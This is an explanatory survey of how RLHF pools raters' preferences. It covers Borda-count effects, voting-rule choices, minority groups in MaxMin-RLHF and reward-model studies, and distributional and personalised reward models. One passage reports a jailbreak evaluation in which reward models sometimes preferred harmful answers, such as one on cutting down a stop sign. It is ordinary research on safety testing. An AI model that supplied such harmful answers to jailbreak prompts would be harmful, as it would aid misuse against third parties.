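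The example works only if raters mostly see outputs that the reference model almost never writes. In ordinary RLHF, many of the outputs come from the reference model or from a policy trained from it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference model, so the exponential result may not apply to typical training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

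### The choice of which pairs to compare

When developers sample some outputs more often than others, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which wins against frequently sampled outputs count for more. The scores can therefore depend on which other outputs raters saw, even with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of user. One kind values outputs A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility, at 5. If C makes up 2% of the outputs that raters see, and A and B share the rest equally, the pooled reward model scores B highest. If C makes up 4%, it scores A highest. Only the share of C has changed, and neither kind of user values C most.

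Shirali and colleagues examined how often sampling weights affect the ranking of answers, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each answer's utility for different political groups from how often each group picked it, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling weights. Changing the weights could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to change the ranking. The study was a simulation based on real opinions, not a test of raters comparing chatbot outputs.

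Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because each copy adds more comparisons against the same kind of output. Conitzer and colleagues point out that Borda count badly violates "independence of clones", the principle that adding a copy of one option shouldn't affect whether another option wins. They expect near-duplicates to be common among chatbot answers, since a model may give almost the same answer several times.

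Pooling can also favour a compromise that few people want much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, but the medium summary gets the highest score because raters prefer it in 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others. Even with this small margin, a policy trained with a weak enough KL penalty would converge on the medium summary.

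The same issues affect leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model may not have the highest average utility. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking can depend on which models the site pairs.

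### What rater information restores

Knowing which choices came from the same person recovers some of the missing information. Shirali and colleagues consider two levels of detail.

Suppose half of raters prefer A by 6 units of reward and half prefer B by 2. The average gap is 2 in favour of A, which would give A an 88% chance of being chosen. But A wins only 56% of the pooled choices, because the logistic curve flattens out and a very strong preference adds few wins beyond those from a moderately strong one. The pooled model therefore fits a gap of about 0.2 instead of 2. Recording when the same person has made two choices, without identifying the person, is a simple way to help reveal this disagreement.

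Knowing which choices came from the same person helps to measure that disagreement. If people's preferences differ, someone who picked A once is more likely than average to pick it again. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of choices by the same person, use it to estimate how much the gap varies between people, and correct DPO's loss accordingly. In a small simulation with three kinds of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the outputs with the highest average utility. But the correction is approximate and becomes unreliable when people differ a lot.

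The more demanding option is to have every kind of rater judge every pair, then keep only the pairs on which they all agree. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and choose independently, their odds multiply, so the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B equal exp(g₁ + g₂ + …), where g₁, g₂ and so on are the raters' utility gaps between A and B. Dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of raters gives the average gap exactly.

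In the grant example, a representative panel has four high-income raters and one low-income rater. Their gaps in favour of the information add up to 10 − 4 × 0.1 = 9.6, or 1.92 per rater, which is the difference between the average utilities of 2 and 0.08. With a total gap of 9.6, the information wins by about 15,000 to 1 among unanimous panels, but only about 5% of panels would be unanimous.

Discarding the other 95% is wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid it. With more than three kinds of user, any loss of this type that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the users disagree. They suggest it may be more practical to fit a separate reward model to each kind of user and average the scores.

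Keeping only unanimous pairs also works only if every panel includes each group and raters sometimes make errors. If high-income raters always picked the opposite of what low-income raters picked, no panel with both groups would be unanimous. And if developers drew five raters at random, about a third of panels would have no low-income member.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled, anonymous choices agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous choices raised agreement to 93.9%, and for DPO it raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. Pooling therefore reduced agreement in this test, but did far less harm than in the worst cases.

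### When majorities go in circles

So far the target has been average utility. Another possible target is to agree with the majority on every pair, but no set of scores can do this when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Agreement requires only that an output scores higher than another whenever a majority prefers it, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't help when there is a cycle. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences rank the outputs, and any scores that decrease down that ranking agree with every majority.

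How often cycles occur depends on how people's preferences are distributed. Liu and colleagues found a cycle in about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three outputs. They also proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of outputs grows, assuming each rater draws a ranking at random and no output is much more likely than the others to come first.

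Real preferences have more structure. For example, if people differ only in the length they prefer, and each likes an answer less the further it is from that length, majority preferences can't form a cycle. A cycle may also be harmless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three outputs form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them, so the fourth should clearly win.

Even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle, the fitted scores may not follow them. In another of their examples, two raters rank three outputs A > B > C and three rank them C > A > B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Nash learning picks it. The Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score, because A beats B unanimously.

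This isn't obviously a mistake. No rater ranks A last, while two of the five rank C last. Borda count favours broad acceptability here, and majority rule favours the first choice of three of the five raters.

### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three established voting rules pick three different winners.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
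| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Borda count picks C, which is first or second for 19 of the 23 voters. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, picks B. A pooled reward model would also score C highest, but developers who use one rarely present it as a choice of voting rule.

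No rule for combining rankings avoids every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting two other conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The second is that the group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Borda count doesn't meet the second condition, which is why showing raters more of output C could change the order of A and B in the earlier example.

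Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule for combining raters' judgments explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the outputs for each prompt, a chosen voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. This is simple, but a jury of five costs about five times as much as a single rater.

In a second version, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would score an output. They then generate a large set of profiles that represents everyone the system will affect, predict a score for each profile, and combine the scores. This could correct for an unrepresentative group of raters, but only if the characteristics predict preferences. In PluriHarms, such characteristics explained little of the variation.

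Developers could also use the predicted scores to simulate a vote. They could use the winning answers for supervised fine-tuning, or hold the vote each time a user sends a prompt. The vote could pick several answers for the chatbot to list, which would suit questions that divide people.

A voting rule can also encourage people to misreport their preferences. Suppose three people score an answer and the group's score is the average. If two give it 6 and the third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third person can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0, but the median would stay at 6. Borda count can also be manipulated, since ranking a strong rival last helps one's favourite. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a chatbot might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the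 incentive, such as following the preferences of one person chosen at random.

### Whether average utility is the right aim

Using distortion as a measure assumes that average utility is the goal, which is open to dispute. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population, because the average can be high even when some people get very bad results. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of goal a social and policy question, and accept that policymakers might want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

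A technical argument for averaging is that the ranking of outputs by average utility doesn't depend on the zero point of anyone's utilities, which comparisons don't reveal. Shifting one person's zero point moves every output's average by the same amount. But it can change who appears to be worst off, which is a problem for methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that try to help the worst-off group.

Averaging has a similar problem with units, because the units of each person's estimated reward depend on the size of their errors. Someone who chooses consistently seems to have stronger preferences than someone who wavers, even if the two care equally. Knowing which rater made each choice doesn't fix this, because the choices don't provide a common scale for comparing how much different people care.

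Favouring people with intense preferences can also be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 1,000 units of utility from answers that abuse a rival group, and everyone else would lose 5. The abusive answers raise average utility by about 5 (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 5), but lose 99% of comparisons against ordinary ones. Borda count protects the majority here because it ignores how strongly people feel, which is also why it fails the low-income students.

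Developers could limit this danger by capping utilities (Gölz and colleagues keep them between 0 and 1) or by ruling out abusive answers whatever their scores. Neither method requires ignoring strong preferences altogether. In the grant example, the chatbot could also avoid the conflict by asking whether the student needs financial aid.

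## What happens to minority preferences in trained models

The theorems about Borda counts and distortion assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly. Developers have neither, so experiments are needed to show how minorities fare in practice. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about single reward models, then trained models on the choices of a majority and a minority.

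### A theorem about groups with different preferences

Suppose 80% of raters pick the one-sentence answer about sleep 90% of the time, while the other 20% pick it only 20% of the time. Over all raters, it wins 76% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reward model that fits the pooled choices predicts this 76% rate, which is 14 percentage points from the majority's rate and 56 from the minority's. With two groups, each group's distance from the pooled rate is ε(1 − η), where ε is the difference between the two groups' rates (here 0.7) and η is that group's share of the raters.

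The theorem converts the distance into lost reward. A group's alignment gap is what it would get from the best policy for its own reward model, minus what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled one. Both amounts use the group's own reward model and subtract the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that

alignment gap ≥ C · ε(1 − η) / β²,

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and C depends on technical properties of the reward model and the policy. The guaranteed loss is therefore larger if the group is small, if its preferences are unusual or if the KL penalty is weak. With three or more groups, ε is how much further the group's choices lie from those of some other group than any third group's do, and the theorem applies only if this number is positive. The outline of the proof squares the difference between the rewards, so ε(1 − η) should probably be squared too, but this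 would not change which groups lose most.

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, but it measures the gap between the policy trained on pooled preferences and one tailored to a particular group. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, whatever reward developers use. The majority has a gap too, and in the 80–20 example the bound on it is a quarter of the bound for the minority. The theorem doesn't show that another single policy would treat the minority better.

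### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing the policy that gives the worst-off group as much reward as possible. Their method has four steps.

1. Developers decide how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each.
2. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of its own raters, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
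4. It trains the policy with PPO. In each round, it finds the group whose average reward is lowest and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

The program needs a record of which choices came from the same person, but not of which group that person belongs to. The last step compares rewards between groups, although people's choices don't reveal a common zero point for those rewards.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority, 80% of the simulated raters, always preferred the text that a classifier scored as more positive, and the minority always preferred the shorter text. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The groups had no real conflict because neither cared about the other's criterion, so a short, positive review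 suited both.

The second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and three pairs of groups. GPT-4 played all the raters, following a written preference for each group. It also judged the trained models' answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu 2. For the first pair of groups, the table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. It also shows the average win rates for all three pairs.

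| Method and ratio of raters | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| Single reward model, 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| Single reward model, 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| Single reward model, 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Worst-off group's reward | – | – | 57% | 57% |

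The accuracy figures are good evidence that pooling can override a minority. If the only problem had been too little data from the smaller group, accuracy would have stayed near 50%. Accuracy of 42% means the reward model had learned to favour answers that this group rejected. The 45% win rate also suggests the smaller group would have been better off without this training.

The evidence that the new method helps is weaker. The method appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fair comparison is with the first row of the table, where its advantage for the second group is about four points, well within the margin of error for so few prompts. Unlike ordinary RLHF, the method also fits separate reward models and aims to help the worst-off group. Training another policy on the average of the separate rewards would show which of these differences matters.

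The groups were also unrealistically easy to tell apart. Everyone in a group followed the same written preference, and the program sorted every simulated person correctly after four rounds. Real raters are less consistent, and they may not fall into two groups.

### Reward models and contested answers

Infinity-Chat, the dataset from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), contains 26,070 prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a motto, all taken from real chatbot conversations. For 50 of these prompts, the researchers gathered 15 varied answers to each and had 25 people score every answer from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers per prompt. All the raters spoke English as their first language and had excellent records on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, so they represented only some of the people who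 use chatbots.

The researchers then measured how closely the scores of six reward models followed the raters' average preference. They did the same for language models acting as judges, and for the probability that ordinary language models gave to each answer. The table shows some of the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | The 375 pairs that divided raters most |
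|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Nemotron reward model, 70B | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| QRM reward model, 27B | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the answer under Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.28 |

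Part of the drop follows from how the researchers selected the pairs. When raters are almost evenly split, the average preference is close to zero for every pair, and the remaining differences are largely luck. Even if opinion is evenly divided and nobody calls a tie, 25 raters will split 15 to 10 or more unevenly about 42% of the time, and no reward model could predict which side will get the majority. The judge and the language model also did worse on these pairs, so the drop is not limited to reward models.

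The low correlations across all 500 pairs are harder to explain away. Scores from five of the six reward models correlated less strongly with the average preference than the probabilities from any of the 56 language models tested. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models mostly learn from pairs with clear differences in quality and from examples on which raters agree. If so, the problem lies in the choice of training data. Training the same reward model on different mixes of easy and contested pairs would test this.

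The comparison provides little evidence about minorities because its target is the average of all 25 raters. A reward model could match that average perfectly and still disagree with the same people every time. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same raters across many prompts and count how often the model disagrees with each one. *Diverging Preferences* has a similar limit because it tested whether reward models recognise contested pairs, not which raters they disagree with.

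### The dispute over similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* claims that language models give much the same answers to open-ended prompts. The paper measures similarity by converting answers to lists of numbers and comparing them, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between 50 answers was above 0.8. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to either a river or a weaver.

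Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of this argument.

A language model labeled what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers. A river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The rest contained many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested with newer models.

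The second is the baseline, for which Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts. Those pairs have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a style even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

The third point of dispute is the remedy. The original paper tested a sampling method called min-p, found that answers stayed similar to one another, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, and that rewording the prompt does, by their measures. For instance, asking the model to be a poet who avoids clichés made the answers more spread out, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. One version of the original paper is milder than the wording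 they quote, and describes training as one part of a broader approach.

Much of the original finding still holds. The original pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The average similarity between one model's answers was 0.805 in the new data, much as before. River metaphors were even more dominant than the original description implied. The re-evaluation's three objections also do not affect the comparison between reward models and raters.

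None of this shows that preference training is the cause. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned the comparison from their pre-training text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of them. A genuine human sample would show whether models' answers are less varied than people's, and testing each model before and after preference training would show whether that training is responsible.

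### Whose opinions models express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used surveys to compare language models' opinions with those of 60 US demographic groups. They found substantial mismatches, as Chakraborty and colleagues note.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) extends the comparison to other countries. The models' answers were closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Prompting a model in a country's language brought its answers closer to that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 tests. The models had evidently learned something about those opinions, even if they did not express them by default. The differences between countries could come from a shortage of text from some of them, from the raters' backgrounds or from pooling, and comparing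 finished models cannot separate these causes.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests reward models directly by measuring which survey answers they score highly. Agreement with the overall opinion of participants in the PRISM dataset ranged from 0.93 for one reward model to 0.73 for another. Agreement varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. Each model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, so having a single reward cannot explain why the models differ so much.

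The reward models tended to favour the same groups. This could be because the models started from language models with similar pre-training, or because similar people supplied the comparisons. Training reward models from the same language model on comparisons by different groups of raters would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Models before and after training

Comparing a model with its own earlier version rules out pre-training as the source of any change. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) tested how well two versions of Llama 2 7B reproduced the spread of people's answers to survey questions. On an error measure where lower is better, the base model scored 0.173 and the chat version scored 0.308. The chat version had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which stage raised the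 error. After both versions were fine-tuned on survey data, they scored 0.106 and 0.109, so the chat version could still learn to reproduce a range of opinions.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures the effect of each training stage separately, though it measures variety in outputs, not opinions. In one series of models, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 64% of the base model's variety in solutions to school mathematics problems. In another, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers removed 37% on the same problems. Neither reduction requires disagreement among raters. For stories, both series lost 63% of the base model's variety, but judges preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

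*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can either reduce or increase variety, depending on the model and the data. It cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which PPO reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in responses to general instructions.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained a separate copy of a model towards each side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each of two answers expressed one side of a difference. They then tested both copies for each difference on new questions.

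After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the first pass through the data, models chose the trained side for nearly all new questions. The change carried over to subjects not in the training data and to answers in the models' own words. It also occurred with DPO and RLHF.

Models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, especially with more training or a weaker KL penalty. They mostly failed on questions where they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, so outright refusal explains only a small part of the loss. Further training on recognising the two views restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' default answers.

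The model may therefore stop giving a minority's preferred answer by default, and asking for that answer may also work less well. This weakens the argument that a single default is acceptable because users can say what they want, though the training was more one-sided than that of ordinary chatbots.

The experiment also shows that the effect does not require a single reward model, since it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model. In the standard DPO and RLHF runs, every comparison favoured the same side, so strong training towards one view was enough to produce the effect without any disagreement to pool. Pooling conflicting preferences could still cause the same harm in ordinary RLHF, because a small KL weight can make a model give the answer preferred by a modest majority almost every time.

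A single reward also does not always produce this result. Dierking and colleagues tested a method that maximises one reward while keeping the proportions of different views close to a target the developer chooses. The method raised the reward on one cultural difference and, on another, moved the model's default answers closer to the target.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Several explanations predict that a tuned model will favour some people's views. Researchers could separate these explanations by starting from one base model, using raters from known groups, and changing one thing at a time.

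| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Fit one reward model to everyone, or fit one to each group and average the scores | Averaging separate scores serves the minority better |
| Rater selection | Have different people judge the same outputs | The model's views follow those of its raters |
| Instructions | Give the same raters different criteria | The model's views change although the raters have not |
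| Strength of optimisation | Vary the KL weight while keeping the reward model fixed | The minority's preferred outputs disappear as the penalty weakens |
| Pre-training data | Give different base models the same preference training | Differences between the base models persist |

In the test of pooling, neither policy should be given information about who is asking. Otherwise, an improvement might come from adapting answers to the user rather than from combining the raters' preferences differently. Developers would also have to put the groups' scores on a common scale before averaging them.

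Experiments on minority preferences should use disagreement that comes from people with lasting preferences. Dierking and colleagues introduced disagreement in some of their RLHF runs by reversing the preferred answer for a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, which resembles raters making mistakes more than it resembles a minority with consistent views.

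## Reward models that represent differences between people

A reward model can represent disagreement without information about who the raters are, by giving each output a range of scores instead of one. The range shows which outputs divide people, but it is the same for everyone. A personalised reward model uses some information about each person to give them their own score for each output, so different answers can score highest for different people.

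### A range of scores for each output

In distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model predicts a probability distribution over scores for each output. One version uses a normal distribution, so the network returns an average μ and a standard deviation s. It predicts a comparison as if it drew one score at random for each output and the higher score won:

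P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, but here the standard deviation can differ between outputs. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

Another version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each one a probability. A's chance of winning is the probability that its score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This version can put half the probability on a high score and half on a low one, which suits an answer that people either love or hate.

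The spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons. To measure it across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance,

r² = V / (V + S),

where V is the variance of the outputs' average scores and S is the average of their squared standard deviations. If no output had any spread, r² would be 1. The researchers applied this to the chatbot comparisons in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness.

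| Labels used for training | r², normal distribution | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected more hidden context in the mixture than in either part, although neither was given the information that there were two sets of instructions. However, the values depend on the version. One version gives 0.53 for the mixture and the other gives 0.53 for harmlessness alone, so a single value is hard to interpret without a comparison.

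Developers can also use the spread to score outputs cautiously. One test prompt is a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the harmful answer has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer ranks higher by average score. If developers instead rank each output by the score it has a 99% chance of exceeding, the refusal ranks higher, with −0.2 against −3.7 for the harmful answer.

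The next table shows the results for the 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks. All the reward models were trained on both kinds of label.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
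| List of scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best result, failures fell from 47 pairs to 25, but accuracy in predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell by two percentage points. The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model when they ranked answers by the average.

Cautious scoring makes sense for safety, because an answer that some raters strongly reject is often one that nobody should get. It is less suitable for taste, because a poem that half of readers love and half dislike would score lower than one that everybody finds acceptable.

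In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons alone also do not determine the size of the spread. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 16% chance of clearing the high one. In a normal distribution, the bars are then one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1.

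Fang and colleagues report better results on four datasets whose raters disagreed, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But they took the extra labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. These labels may capture little of the disagreement between people, so the fitted spread could partly reflect how hard the judge is to predict.

A separate distribution for each output also cannot show whether the people who like one output also like another. In the earlier example, raters split evenly between the one-sentence answer about sleep and either version of the plan, but 99% preferred the plan without the typo. If the distributions are normal, the two even splits require all three averages to be equal, so the reward model would predict an even split between the two plans as well.

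### A score for each person

Knowing who is asking helps a model pick the preferred answer only if people differ consistently. If p is the probability that a particular person prefers A, this knowledge raises the best possible success rate from max(E[p], 1 − E[p]) to E[max(p, 1 − p)]. When 70% of choices favour the one-sentence answer, the rate rises from 70% to 100% if 70% of users always choose that answer and the rest never do. If every user chooses it 70% of the time, the rate stays at 70%.

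Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this argument to motivate a reward with two parts:

r(person, output) = w(person) · φ(output).

The features φ(output) are a list of numbers that describe the output as an answer to its prompt, and they are the same for everyone. The weights w(person) measure how much that person values each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

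Suppose there are two features, brevity and detail. The one-sentence answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail, and the plan scores 0.3 and 0.9. Half the raters weight brevity at 5 and detail at 0. For them, the sentence leads by 5 × 0.6, or 3 points, so they pick it 95% of the time. The other half weight brevity at 0 and detail at 6. For them, the plan leads by 6 × 0.5, also 3 points, so they pick the sentence only 5% of the time. Each answer wins half of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model gives both the same score, although no rater is indifferent.

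Developers do not need to name the features in advance. They need the usual comparisons and an ID number for each rater, which can be anonymous. Training adjusts the feature network and all the raters' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on rewards computed with each rater's own weights. The learned features may not correspond to any simple idea such as brevity, because many combinations of features and weights give the same rewards.

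For a new person, developers freeze the features and fit only the weights, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Suppose both weights start at zero, so each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and the person picks the one-sentence answer. With a step size of 1, each weight changes by the difference between the two answers on that feature (0.6 for brevity and −0.5 for detail) multiplied by the 50% prediction error, so the weights become 0.3 and −0.25.

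The new weights also apply to other prompts. If a short recipe scores 0.6 higher than a long one on brevity and 0.4 lower on detail, the model now predicts a 57% chance that this person will prefer the short one, even though they have never compared recipes.

To make the chatbot's answers reflect the personal score, Barreto and colleagues use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged but requires more computation for each answer. They suggest that developers could instead train several policies on different mixtures of the features and combine them according to each person's weights.

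Reward features drop the assumption that all raters have the same utility, but still rely on each person's utility being stable, at least for a while. Barreto and colleagues point out that someone may want different things at work and at home, so a "person" in the formula could also represent just one of someone's roles.

### Other ways to represent a person

P-RLHF, which Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi introduced in 2024, learns an embedding for each rater. This is a list of numbers that the reward model receives with the prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, give its loss as

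α · (loss with the rater's own embedding) + (1 − α) · (loss with a general embedding).

Developers train the general embedding on everyone's choices, so it captures pooled preferences and the reward model can use it for a new person. They can also add an embedding of written information about the user.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses an encoder network to compute the list of numbers, or latent variable, from a person's past comparisons. The reward model then uses this variable to score outputs. Adding a new person requires some of their comparisons but no further training. A known weakness is posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns to score outputs without using the latent variable, so the scores are the same for everyone.

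Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), from Bose and colleagues in 2025, is similar to reward features. Freedman (2026) explains in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that LoRe learns a few shared reward functions, called bases, and represents each person by a set of weights on them. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a taste for long answers and a taste for short ones need separate bases. Freedman allows negative weights, so one basis can represent both.

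| Method | What represents a person | What happens with a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Weights on learned features | Fit the weights |
| P-RLHF | A learned embedding | Start with the general embedding |
| VPL | A latent variable | Run the encoder on the person's comparisons |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | Fit the weights |

To train any of these, developers usually need to know which choices came from the same rater. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called P3L, tested on simulated driving and robotics, not on language models. P3L learns to describe each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the losing behaviour's list from the winning one's, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions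 in which these differences vary most. A new user's comparisons determine the weight on each direction.

P3L is consistent with the proofs that anonymous choices can hide disagreement, because it learns little about people's tastes from those choices. Swapping the winner and the loser only reverses the difference between them, and principal component analysis treats a difference and its reverse alike, apart from subtracting the average first. The directions therefore mostly describe how the behaviours differ, and P3L uses the new user's own choices to learn what that user wants.

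The table shows average results for users who each wanted one of four things.

| Test | Single reward model | VPL | P3L, anonymous raters | P3L, known raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, choices predicted | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Kitchen robot, choices predicted | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| Kitchen robot, tasks completed | 0% | 10.3% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

In the kitchen, the anonymous version predicted most choices correctly, but policies trained on its rewards hardly ever completed the user's preferred task.

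### Gains in tests with language models

Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on about 60,000 pairs of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They simulated 120 raters by weighting the four scores differently for each. When most raters cared mainly about one score, personalisation made little difference for two of three new raters, because good answers tended to do well on all four scores.

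When the researchers gave raters opposite weights, the single reward model's accuracy fell to chance, while reward features worked about as well as before. With ten comparisons from each of three new people, reward features beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro for two people and roughly matched both models for the third. The language models received the same comparisons in their prompts. Both are now old, so current ones might do better.

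In another test, the raters cared about simple features such as length and the number of adjectives. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 40 answers. After the personalised model received 30 comparisons from a new person, its choice suited that person better 66% of the time, not counting ties.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the benefit depended largely on how much people disagreed.

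| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% dissented | Benefit of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people with opposing preferences | 100% | 98% | Largest |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | Substantial |
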